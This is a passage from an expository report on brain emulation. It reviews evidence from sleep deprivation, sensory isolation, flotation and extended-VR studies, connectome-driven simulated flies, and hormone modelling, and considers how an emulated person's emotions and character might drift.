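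The most dangerous design has no sleep process. A team might create it by accident if they built a good model of how neurons learn and treated sleep as a detail to add later. Suppose learning strengthened the average synapse by 1% a day (an invented figure) and nothing weakened it. Synapses would be twice as strong after 70 days and about 38 times as strong after a year. Real synapses have a maximum strength, so many would be at or near it long before the year ended. Memories and habits depend on some connections being stronger than others, and those differences would shrink as the weaker connections caught up. The emulated person could therefore lose both new memories and the character they had when they were scanned.

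This prediction depends on Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis being roughly right. If waking doesn't strengthen synapses overall, or if something other than sleep restores the balance, the damage would be smaller. Switching off learning altogether would prevent the damage, but she would then be unable to form new memories.

A sleep-deprived volunteer resembles an emulation that never sleeps for a few days at most. The volunteer's sleep pressure keeps rising, which makes her miserable but eventually forces her to sleep. No one in Waters and colleagues' review stayed awake for more than 11 days. Nothing would force an emulation without sleep pressure to sleep, and she might feel perfectly alert while her memories faded.

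An emulation would also recover differently from a human volunteer. Volunteers' hallucinations usually go away after a few long nights of sleep because the connections that store their memories are still largely intact. If an emulation's synapses had spent a year at their maximum strength, adding sleep afterwards could weaken them all but could not restore the original differences between them. Her engineers would have to restart her from a copy saved earlier, and she would lose all her memories since then.

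## Sensory isolation and long stays in virtual reality

An emulated person would get every sight, sound and touch from software. The software might supply too little, such as a silent grey room, or plenty that differed from what her own eyes and skin used to send. Volunteers have experienced rough versions of both, the first in isolation chambers and flotation tanks, which reduce what reaches the senses, and the second in virtual reality (VR) headsets, which replace it.

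### The McGill isolation experiments

In 1951, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began studying what happens to people who get almost no varied sensation. Volunteers lay on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle. They wore translucent goggles, which let in light but no shapes, and cardboard gauntlets over their forearms and hands.

Some students lasted six days, with short breaks for food, according to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*. Others gave up after one day despite the $20 wage. Many hallucinated. One watched giant false teeth float down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets hit his arm when a small rocket ship fired at him. Two students each felt that they had two bodies, lying side by side on the bed.

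*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) lists impaired thinking, childish emotional responses, disturbed vision and altered brain waves among the effects of sensory isolation. Donald Hebb, the senior psychologist at McGill, concluded in 1958 that "the personality can be badly deformed simply by modifying the perceptual environment".

Hebb's claim goes further than the evidence. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left the cubicle. Afterwards they had headaches, couldn't study and wrote clumsily, but Time reported that these effects sometimes lasted as long as 24 hours. This looks like a severe but temporary state, with no sign of a lasting change in character. The students who stayed for six days were the ones who could stand it, so their experience probably understates how bad six days would be for an average person.

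In the McGill cubicle, light reached the students' eyes and the bed pressed against their backs, but nothing varied. This resembles a signal stuck at a constant value more than a missing one. Engineers might well test a newly started emulation in a blank, quiet virtual room to keep things simple. That would recreate the McGill conditions, except that the emulation, unlike the students, couldn't leave.

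### Emergency trays and panic buttons

Other laboratories soon confined people in tank respirators, which hospitals used for polio patients, or immersed them in body-temperature water with a breathing mask. Nearly all of these laboratories found that mental performance fell. But the volunteers also got strong hints that something alarming was about to happen, and Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested how much effect the hints could have on their own.

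In one experiment, 20 male students were paid to spend four hours alone in a room with little sensory deprivation. It had a desk, two comfortable chairs, good lighting, iced water and a sandwich, and the students could hear voices, cars and birdsong. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, who asked whether they had ever fainted. Drugs and medical instruments lay on a tray marked "Emergency Tray". These students signed an intimidating release form, heard that hallucinations and disorientation were not unusual, and received a red button that set off an alarm. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them they were in the control group.

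The ten students who had received the warnings did worse on 13 of 14 scores from tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of sensory deprivation. Six of the differences were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. The warned students saw the walls waver and objects on the desk move about. Most became restless after the first hour, and one pressed the button. Most of the control group sat quietly or added up columns of numbers, but one knocked on the window to get out three minutes before the end.

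The experiment's groups were small, and the experimenter who judged each student's distress knew which group the student was in. Orne and Scheibe also noted that, because they had not restricted the students' senses, their results don't show what true restriction does. The effects were also much milder than at McGill: a wall that seemed to waver after four hours, compared with a rocket ship firing pellets. Expectation probably made the McGill results more dramatic, but nobody has shown that it produced all of them.

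Asking an emulated woman every hour whether she felt unreal or detached would give her the same sort of hint as the emergency tray. Engineers could measure the effect of such hints by starting two copies of her in the same surroundings and warning only one about what might go wrong.

### Relief in a flotation tank

Flotation tanks reduce sensation at least as thoroughly as the McGill cubicle, yet people find them soothing. A floater lies on her back in shallow water with so much Epsom salt in it that she can't sink. The tank minimizes light, sound, smell, touch, temperature differences and the sense of gravity, and she hardly moves.

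*The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018) is the best-controlled test of the immediate effects of floating. All 31 participants had an anxiety disorder, and 29 also had major depression. They had high anxiety sensitivity, a fear of the bodily sensations of anxiety, such as a pounding heart. Each person floated for 90 minutes and watched a nature documentary for 90 minutes, about a week apart and in random order.

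Anxiety and muscle tension fell more after floating than after the film, and people felt more serene. Diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, dropped by about 13 points during the float and by about 1 during the film. Participants felt their breathing and heartbeat much more strongly in the pool. Most didn't notice their heartbeat during the film, but many felt it in their chest, ears, eyes and scalp while floating. People who feared such sensations still rated them as more pleasant in the pool than during the film. Awareness of the stomach and gut did not increase.

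Participants knew whether they were floating or watching television, so some of the relief may have come from expecting it. They had also all floated before, in an earlier study of 50 people, *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, and people who hated it would have been less likely to return. Diastolic blood pressure, which is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, did fall in every participant. But the warm water may have lowered it by widening the blood vessels, even if the lack of sights and sounds had no effect.

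Some evidence suggests that the relief can last and that people will keep attending sessions. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, gave 25 people with generalised anxiety twelve sessions and kept another 25 on a waiting list. According to Feinstein and colleagues, those who floated had fewer symptoms, and the improvement was still present six months later. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it get no attention and no reason to expect improvement. In *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, 75 anxious and depressed people had six sessions, with two groups floating and the others lying in a reclining chair. The floating groups attended 85% and 89% of their sessions.

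There are probably several reasons the floaters were calm and the McGill subjects were miserable. The floaters stayed for about an hour instead of days, expected to relax, and had their heartbeat and breathing to attend to. If the brain weights each signal by its reliability, as the predictive theories of emotion propose, then reducing signals from outside should make those from the heart and lungs count for more. In the pool, these organs were working normally and nothing was happening, so their signals indicated that all was well.

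An emulated woman with a poor body simulator might have a heartbeat that never changed, or no heartbeat at all. She might not notice this in a crowded virtual street, but alone in a dark virtual bedroom she would have little else to notice. Flotation studies can't show what this would be like, because all their participants had beating hearts. They do suggest that engineers shouldn't judge an emulation's inner-body signals by how she feels in busy surroundings.

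### Winters in Antarctica

Crews who spend the winter at Antarctic research stations live for months with the same few people, the same rooms and a white landscape. The review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* describes a 14-month mission at Germany's Neumayer III station. The crew's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, shrank by about 7%. Crew members also had less BDNF, a protein that helps neurons grow and survive, and did worse on tests of spatial thinking and selective attention.

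The same review reports that several brain regions shrank in crews at Concordia, a station more than 3,000 metres up on the polar plateau. The loss had partly reversed five months after the mission ended, and people who slept well lost less. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports that a 14-month Antarctic stay also reduced grey matter in the orbitofrontal cortex. This area overlaps with the region whose damage disrupted the decisions of Damasio's patients.

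It's hard to say which part of an Antarctic winter does the harm. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history* lists both the barren environment and the long physical and social isolation at the Neumayer station as stressors. It also notes that the hippocampus is dense with receptors for stress hormones, which makes it vulnerable. If the damage comes through cortisol, an emulation with constant cortisol might escape it even if it were just as bored. If the damage comes from having too little to see and learn, a body with perfectly simulated hormones wouldn't prevent it.

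Isolation experiments on the ground can remove the cold and the danger. In the MARS500 project in Moscow, volunteers spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft. Scans afterwards showed altered wiring near the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people direct attention and think about others' viewpoints. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports that researchers attributed this to the cramped space and the lack of stimulation. But *Brains in space* notes that few laboratory isolation studies last 60 days or more.

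*Brains in space* also links monotony and confinement to low mood, mistakes at work and conflict within crews. These could plausibly be the start of a change in how someone treats others, but a quarrel in the ninth month is weak evidence of what a person will be like at home a year later. The brain scans don't settle this either, because they show a smaller dentate gyrus, not a change in personality. Crew members are also unusual people who volunteered and had company throughout. An emulation that its owners ran alone would be more isolated than anyone at Neumayer.

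Whether an emulated brain could change in this way depends on its brain model. A model with a fixed number of neurons and no BDNF can't lose tissue, but it could still learn from dull surroundings that the world is dull.

### A working week in a headset

Virtual reality comes closer to the life that most designers imagine for an emulation. The senses stay busy, but software decides what they receive.

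*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022) is the longest controlled experiment on extended stays in virtual reality covered here. Sixteen university employees and researchers did their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in a consumer headset and five more at a desk with a comparable screen. Half began with the headset. The virtual office was deliberately ordinary, with one browser window, a keyboard and a view of the wearer's own hands, so that the comparison would show the drawbacks of the headset itself.

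Participants filled in questionnaires up to five times a day. These are some of the weekly averages:

| Measure | In VR | At a desk |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 46.5 | 34.4 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 2.45 |
| Comfort over the last two hours (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 5.31 |
| Anxiety | 5.30 | 2.42 |
| Negative mood | 11.97 | 11.11 |
| Simulator sickness | 34.3 | 9.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Positive mood and heart rate did not differ clearly, although the researchers had usable heart data for only ten people. They report a 19% rise in anxiety in their summary, but their own averages would make it more than double. The sickness scores fall into the worst category on the usual scale, which covers symptoms such as nausea, headache and eye strain.

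Two more people dropped out on the first day. The averages leave out these two, who fared worst, and so make VR look better than it was. One had regular migraines, which the weight of the headset triggered. The other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours.

The interviews were more mixed than the scores. Nine of the sixteen participants liked the isolation because it helped them concentrate, and two said they sometimes forgot they were wearing a headset. Three found it "a bit scary" not to see who was in the room with them. Three participants preferred working in VR. People's sense of being present in the virtual office averaged only 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 6.

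Much of the discomfort would not occur in an emulation, which would have no headset pressing on its face and no screen a few centimetres from its eyes. The effect on mood was also much smaller than the effect on comfort, and the headaches may have caused it. Biener and colleagues did not measure personality or values, and five days would have been too short to distinguish a lasting change in either from a temporary one.

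In an earlier experiment, 27 people worked for eight hours in a virtual office and in a real one. Some needs mattered only during long use, including the need to belong and the need for a sense of oneself in the virtual world. A test of an emulation's surroundings that lasted only an afternoon could miss both needs.

### Stays of 12 to 100 hours

Studies of longer continuous periods in VR have had only one or two participants. In Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues' *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, two people used commercial VR programs for 12 hours and rated their sickness every hour. Biener and colleagues describe the participants' symptoms as mild. In Steinicke and Bruder's *Im Selbstversuch 24 Stunden in der virtuellen Realität* (2015; a self-experiment of 24 hours in virtual reality), the only participant was Steinicke himself, who spent two hours at a time in an isolated virtual world, with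 ten-minute breaks. They measured how his perception, thinking and movement changed over the day. He knew what the experiment was for, and there was nobody to compare him with.

The artist Thorsten Wiedemann spent 48 hours in virtual reality as a performance, guided by a companion he trusted. He told Motherboard that he had two panic attacks, the second after about 26 hours, when his heart was beating too fast. The Independent's *Man spends 48 hours immersed in virtual reality in artistic experiment* reports that he came fairly close to giving up but finished the next day. He normally has a panic attack about once every two years, so two in two days are probably not a coincidence. But he was also performing in public and far from his usual routine, and VR may have contributed less than either of those.

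Chris Miranda, who worked for a VR company and hosted a podcast about the technology, spent 100 hours in VR out of curiosity. According to UploadVR's *ResearchVR Episode 28*, he slept and even showered in it. His stay shows that an enthusiast can last that long, but it is little evidence of how most people would fare.

Newer research hasn't gone much further. *Usage Matters* (2026) notes that nearly all experiments on presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, use short laboratory sessions, and that the effects of sessions lasting hours or use over weeks "remain underexplored". *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) reviews VR as a way to help people in isolated places. In one study it covers, people found the system easier to use over time but felt less present in it. Personnel at Alert, a Canadian military station in the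 high Arctic, lost interest in VR and preferred other ways to relax.

If presence fades with familiarity, an emulated woman might become skilled at living in her virtual house without ever feeling at home there. The Arctic personnel had other ways to relax, though, while she would have only the virtual environment.

### Feeling detached afterwards

Some people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings after using VR, as many sleep-deprived volunteers and some people with spinal injuries do. *Out-of-Body Experience in Virtual Reality Induces Acute Dissociation* (Van Heugten–van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2018) reports deliberately inducing this feeling in 25 healthy people. They wore headsets showing live video from a camera placed in front of them, so they saw themselves from outside. This was a pilot study designed to make people feel separated from their bodies, so it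 can't show how often ordinary VR has this effect.

Road to VR's *Users Feeling ‘Stuck in Virtual Reality’ After Removing Their Headset* describes a small share of users who still feel they are in virtual reality after taking the headset off. In Biener and colleagues' study, one woman sometimes felt over the weekend that she was still wearing her headset, and another participant was sleepy and dizzy for about two hours.

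These feelings seem to come from moving between two worlds with different rules. Someone who spends an afternoon getting used to virtual hands that look slightly wrong has to readjust to her real ones afterward. An emulated person would make the move only once, when she first woke up in software, so her detachment might be strongest in the first weeks and then fade. But her memories of the physical world would stay accurate, and she might keep noticing the difference for as long as she remembered how that world felt.

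### Living in a different virtual body

An emulated person would probably get a generic body at first. In a University of Würzburg dissertation, Gall reports that people respond more emotionally to virtual events when they feel that the virtual body belongs to them. They can feel this way even about a body with an implausible anatomy. So a generic body need not dull a person's emotions if she comes to feel that it is hers. If she never did, she might react with less emotion to a friend's bad news.

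A body may also affect behaviour through what it suggests about its owner. Psychologists use the term Proteus effect for the idea that people given a virtual body start to act as they think someone with that body would. For example, a shy man in a tall body might bargain harder.

As with the emergency tray, volunteers in these experiments can often guess what the researchers hope to see. Researchers showed the procedure of one VR experiment on the sense of self to people online, who never put on a headset, and their expectations matched the ratings of the actual participants. As with the testosterone research, a result from a small sample also needs confirming in a large one.

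An hour in a taller body influences a volunteer only through what she thinks of tall people. Over thirty years, she would also be influenced by everyone she met treating her as tall. If a woman of seventy received the body of a twenty-year-old, strangers might stop offering her a seat and start ignoring her advice. People adjust to changes in how others see them, so her character could drift even if her hormones were simulated perfectly.

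### When the volunteer can't leave

Every volunteer in these experiments still had a real body, with adrenal glands that released cortisol and a heart that sped up when something frightened them. They also knew where they really were. Researchers describe VR as producing illusions, such as being in another place or owning another body, and assume that users know these are illusions.

Users rely on this knowledge to manage their emotions. In *What's in a BIP?* (2026), a study of breaks in the feeling of presence, participants had to cross a plank over a virtual drop. One woman calmed herself with the thought that "since this is an experimentation, there must be a floor". Another participant used the same reasoning twice to get across. All 14 participants described being aware of reality at some point, and one said that her mind was in VR but her bodily sensations were "more in reality".

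An emulated woman could tell herself that the drop was only software, but she would be software too, and whether the fall hurt would depend on how somebody had programmed it. She could not rely on the thought of a real floor beneath her to calm down, and she might need to get better at other methods, such as trusting the people who ran her. If she had good reason not to trust them, she would be frightened more often.

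The volunteers also got regular breaks from VR. In Biener and colleagues' study, people rated their comfort about the same at the start of each day in both conditions, and the ratings diverged only once they had been working. An evening without the headset seems to have erased the difference. Sickness and eye strain were already higher in VR at the start of the day, but people were wearing the headset by then because they filled in the questionnaire on the virtual screen. An emulation would get no such break unless someone built it a better environment to spend it in.

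A brain can adapt to a fault that stays constant. *Just Roll with It* (2025) examined the sickness people feel when their eyes detect movement but their inner ear doesn't. Each extra minute in VR raised the odds of a worse rating by 11%, while repeated exposure cut those odds by 75%, enough to offset about 13 extra minutes (1.11¹³ ≈ 4). The 11% rise can't continue indefinitely, because it would multiply the odds by more than 500 within an hour. Eye strain in the working week also fell faster in VR than at the desk.

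In an emulation, the same program could compute what the eyes see and what the inner ear senses, so the two need never disagree. If they did, a fixed delay between them would be easier to adapt to than one that changed with the load on the computer. VR designers already rely on people's ability to tolerate such mismatches. In a technique called redirected walking, they alter a user's path through a real room without the user noticing, so that the user can explore a large virtual world in a small room.

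Adaptation would also hide flaws in the simulation. After a week in VR, two of Biener and colleagues' participants were "amazed by how detailed the real world is", presumably because they had stopped noticing how coarse the virtual one was. An emulated woman would never leave VR, so she would never get that reminder. She might stop missing smells if her virtual world had none, or come to see stiff faces as normal if every face in it were a little stiff. She might then find a biological human, seen through a camera, oddly excitable.

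A permanent lack of variety would be more dangerous than a permanent distortion, because it gives the brain less to learn from. The Concordia crews' brains had partly recovered five months after they left, and the McGill students' hallucinations ended when their isolation did. There is no evidence on people who never leave such conditions. The philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed a code of conduct for VR that would warn users about possible personality changes, according to Mainz University's *First code of conduct for the use of virtual reality established*. They described these changes as a risk to investigate and called for long-term studies.

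Just knowing that they could leave may have helped the volunteers. Wiedemann got through his second panic attack with less than a day to go. An emulated person could have a control that paused her, but she would only resume later in the same room. A control that changed the room, or called someone to talk to, would be closer to what the volunteers had.

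## Computer models of brains with simulated bodies

A simulated animal has only the body its programmers give it, unlike the volunteers in flotation tanks and headsets. By late 2026, researchers had connected models of worm and fly nervous systems to simulated bodies, but nobody had done the same with a model of a whole human brain.

These models start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how researchers make one. They embed a brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through thousands of images, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 this work produced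 a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

A connectome is only a wiring diagram, so researchers have to add rules before it can do anything. In a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection between two neurons is:

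*strength = sign × number of synapses × w*

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits the second. Software predicts the sign from the microscope images. The constant *w* is the same for the whole brain, and Mineault notes that the researchers found it by trial and error. Every neuron also has the same threshold and timing. Although the model is crude, when the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions.

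### The Eon Systems fly

On 7 March 2026, Eon Systems announced what it called the first multi-behaviour brain upload, and the next day its chief executive wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, next to a display of flickering neurons. The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

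The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as an integration of published parts: Shiu's brain model (he is now Eon's head of engineering), a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. A physics engine works out the forces on the body and its contact with the ground. The parts run in a loop:

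1. Something happens to the body. For example, a leg touches sugar, or virtual dust settles on the antennae. The software makes the matching sensory neurons in the brain model fire, at a rate the engineers chose.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads from the sensory neurons through the connectome.
3. The software reads a handful of output neurons, most of which would carry commands from the brain to the body in a living fly. One sets forward speed, two control steering, and others start grooming or feeding.
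4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The fly is now in a slightly different place and senses something different, so the loop starts again.

Eon's engineers acknowledge that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, that they chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video has little effect on what the fly does.

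Independent critics mostly object that little of the behaviour comes from the brain model. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon's fly has none of these neurons. Its legs move because the body's controllers can already produce walking. Three rules could replace the brain model with much the same result: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

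Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body like this can hide errors in the brain. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers turn it into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants researchers to check whether the neurons in a model fire in the same patterns as those of a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing a task.

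Shiu partly agrees with the critics. He told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The demonstration is useful engineering because it shows that a connectome model and a simulated body can exchange signals fast enough to run together, but it is weak evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain.

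### The digital sphinx

A few weeks later, in *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, showing how misleading a model's realistic behaviour can be.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and the researchers set the strength of the connections between them in much the same way as in Shiu's model. The fly's body sent 148 readings of its leg and body angles, and how fast they were changing, to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The links were random, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a living worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. The worm's motor neurons fed an artificial neural network, which controlled 42 motors in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network to copy the joint movements of real walking flies, using reinforcement learning, which rewards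 a program for getting closer to a goal. They never changed the connections between the worm's neurons.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms move by wriggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the trained network had done all the learning, and that the worm's connectome had merely supplied it with varied activity. They also concluded that reinforcement learning can produce convincing behaviour from a wrong model, and that an unrealistic link between an accurate brain and an accurate body makes the whole model meaningless.

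The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* with its reviews in August 2026, and the editors rated the work valuable and the evidence solid. The reviewers pointed out that the researchers had said a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's, but hadn't tested one. They also noted that worms wriggle rhythmically and walking is rhythmic, so the approach might fail for a task like navigating by sight. One reviewer asked how the researchers would have known that their model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly.

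An emulated woman's family would face the same difficulty. Suppose her engineers didn't know exactly how her brain controlled her face and voice, so they trained a network to do it, using years of home videos. The network would learn to produce her laugh at the moments when she used to laugh. Her husband would see the expressions he remembered, even if her cortisol never changed and her heart beat at the same rate whether she was terrified or asleep. The man with a neck injury who still shouted at injustice, but without any heat, had learned those displays himself, while someone else could have added them to an emulation.

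Personality tests would also be less reliable, because both her answers and the behavior that raters judged would pass through the trained network. Engineers could check for this by connecting a different person's brain model to her body. If the body still laughed and gestured like her, the resemblance would be coming from the network, and they would need another way to test her.

### Does the wiring matter?

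Connectomes that include the nerve cord allow models to use less training. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. People soon used it to play the video game Beat Saber, among other stunts. According to Mineault, the maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had been overtrained on one piece of music and didn't work on others.

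*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes FlyGM, a controller with the layout of a fly's connectome, trained by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The fly's wiring reduced errors and sped up learning. This suggests that a fly's wiring suits its body, but a trained network can produce the right movements by a method no fly uses.

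The most informative experiment used an untrained model. In the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, keeping the settings of Shiu's model. They connected the model to the NeuroMechFly body with one fixed rule that converts smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and another that converts leg motor neuron activity into stepping. Neurons in the mushroom body, a centre for smell and memory, also help to steer.

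Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, some behind walls. The table shows the average number of sources they reached.

| Condition | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping the number and signs of its connections | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

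The rewired network is the kind of comparison that the sphinx's reviewers asked for, and here the wiring clearly mattered. In another test, the researchers recorded a fly's leg commands and replayed them with its senses switched off. The fly reached only 2% of the sources, because a recording can't respond when the fly drifts off course. Thompson and Cosmelli gave the same reason for thinking that recorded bodily signals couldn't sustain a brain in a vat.

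The untrained fly found its way by smell even though its smell system was behaving abnormally, so watching only its path through the arena would not have revealed the problem. In a living fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which help to store memories of smells. When Minnick and colleagues tested the model outside the body, an odour activated 68% of them, and two quite different odours activated largely the same cells. The activity also continued after the odour was gone. These faults arose partly because the software had labelled an inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

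The abnormality did affect learning. The fly could learn to avoid one particular odour only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. An emulated person with a similar fault might handle familiar situations competently but have trouble learning from new ones, much as Damasio's theory predicts for a person whose body no longer reacts.

### What the models leave out

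The models differ in how much of the nervous system they include, but they receive few signals from the body.

| Model | Neurons | Signals from body and surroundings | How it moves | Learning while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's fly | About 140,000, brain only | Taste, touch, and vision with little effect | A few neurons trigger ready-made controllers | Largely missing |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | 172,433, brain and nerve cord | Smell and approaching objects | Leg motor neurons set the steps by a fixed rule | One set of synapses can weaken |
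| Digital sphinx | 302, from a worm | Leg and body angles | A trained network works the legs | None in the worm's connections |

The sphinx's joint angles are the only signals in these three models that come from inside a body. None of the three has a heartbeat, a stomach or anything like blood.

Eon Systems says that a living fly's response to the same stimulus changes with hunger, fullness, arousal, mating state, recent experience and neuromodulators, among other things, and that its own model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormones. For example, a thirsty fly extends its proboscis when it tastes water. Water alone had no effect on the feeding neuron in Minnick and colleagues' model, while Shiu's model did respond to it. Without a variable for thirst, either model would respond the same way whether the fly was thirsty or had just drunk.

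Neuromodulators are hard to add because electron microscopes show that two neurons are connected, but not which receptors are present at the synapse or how sensitive they are. Zanichelli and colleagues write that tracking neuromodulators in a living brain is even harder than recording its electrical activity, and that coverage is still sparse. A model where every neuron has one fixed threshold also has nothing for a neuromodulator to act on. Researchers would have to give each type of neuron its own response to each chemical.

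The model also lacks gap junctions, which pass electricity directly between neurons. Minnick and colleagues found that its escape signal reached the neuron that drives the jump only after they added such a connection by hand. They tested 15 known pathways, and seven behaved as the team had specified in advance.

Their fly does have one form of lasting plasticity. A simulated dopamine signal weakens the mushroom body's output synapses, and after training the fly turned away from an odour it had approached before. This is about as close as the simulated animals come to a changed preference. But only one set of synapses could change, and they could only weaken. A person's habits and values presumably depend on many kinds of learning, which different neuromodulators control.

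### Engineering a body's chemistry

Sandberg and Bostrom, who proposed simple hormone models, noted in 2008 that fairly simple models could also predict the oxygen in a patient's blood accurately. They thought this might provide the right link between exertion and the state of the brain. They expected muscles to need more computation, estimating from a simulation of an arm that a body with about 600 realistic muscles would take around a hundred trillion calculations a second. Researchers have since put most of their effort into joints, muscles and contact with the ground, so the body's chemistry, which was expected to be easier to simulate, remains unbuilt.

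A simulator for one hormone needs at least a source, a rate of removal and a feedback loop. Suppose the adrenal glands release cortisol at a rate *s*, and the body clears a fraction *k* of it every hour. The level *C* then changes as follows:

*dC/dt = s − kC*

If a simulated body releases cortisol at a rate *s* and clears it at *k* times its current level *C*, the level settles at *s/k*. If the programmers set *k* 20% too low, the level ends up 25% too high. But cortisol also damps its own release. In a simple model of this feedback, *s = a − gC*, and the level settles at *a/(k + g)*. If *g* is four times the correct *k* (an invented figure), the same mistake raises cortisol by only about 4%.

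An emulated brain that controlled its own simulated glands could therefore correct many of its programmers' errors by changing its own activity. In this example, the hypothalamus would have to keep cortisol release 17% below normal all the time. The emulated woman's simulated blood would test as almost normal, but neurons that handle stress would be in an unusual state all day, and nobody knows how that would affect her temperament.

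A full simulator would need similar equations for every hormone that affects mood, sleep, appetite or sex drive, and for how much of each gets into the brain. The engineers would also have to simulate the pituitary, which hangs beneath the brain, if the scan left it out. The simulated heart and blood vessels would have to respond to nerve signals within a second or so and send back pressure readings with every beat. Meals would have to raise blood sugar and change the appetite hormones over hours.

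Some of this control doesn't involve the brain much. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord that includes the neurons controlling its organs. Most of the neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. If human organs work similarly, a scan of the brain alone would miss many of these local loops, and engineers would have to rebuild them from what is known about people in general.

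The simulator would also need measurements of the individual's body. A brain scan doesn't show how fast a person's liver clears cortisol or how much their heart speeds up when they are frightened. Doctors would have to measure both before the scan, by taking blood samples over several days and recording the person's responses to a standard stressful task.

Some researchers want to give artificial systems a simpler kind of inner regulation. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes that a machine keep internal variables, such as its energy supply or the strain on its motors, within a preferred range. Its reward would fall whenever a variable left that range. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on text and images should also have internal states, and that caring behaviour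 might grow out of sensitivity to them. Neither proposal tries to reproduce a particular person's body, so neither would preserve anyone's character. Candia-Rivera's distinction between variables that affect behaviour and readings that are only recorded is still useful for emulation, because a simulated heart rate that appears on an engineer's screen but never reaches the brain model would do nothing for the emulated person.

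Sandberg and Bostrom also recommended that designers of an untested technology list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. An emulated mouse may be the first good opportunity to check assumptions about body chemistry and organs. With a good enough heart simulator, it should respond to a racing heart as the living mice in Hsueh's experiment did, without being trained to.

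## What the human evidence implies for an emulated mind

Until someone emulates a mouse with a working heart and glands, most inferences about an emulated person must come from studies of living people. The table compares the main findings. "Values" includes generosity, willingness to help and moral judgement.

| Signal altered | Duration | Change in emotion | Change in values | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
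| Movement lost (locked-in syndrome) | Years | 72% rated their lives neutral or better, the rest close to their worst time | Priorities may have shifted, but nobody measured them before the injury | Well-being may take up to a year to settle |
| Most bodily sensation lost (spinal cord injury) | Years | Weaker fear and anger in one study, unchanged or stronger in another | Normal choices in a gambling task; a few men said they fought less | Unknown, because the injury is permanent |
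| Testosterone removed (prostate cancer) | Months or years | 41% higher risk of depression | Not measured | Unclear; breaks in treatment did not lower the risk |
| Vasopressin lost, and probably oxytocin | Years | More anxiety and low mood | Less empathy in some studies | Unknown until a trial of oxytocin reports |
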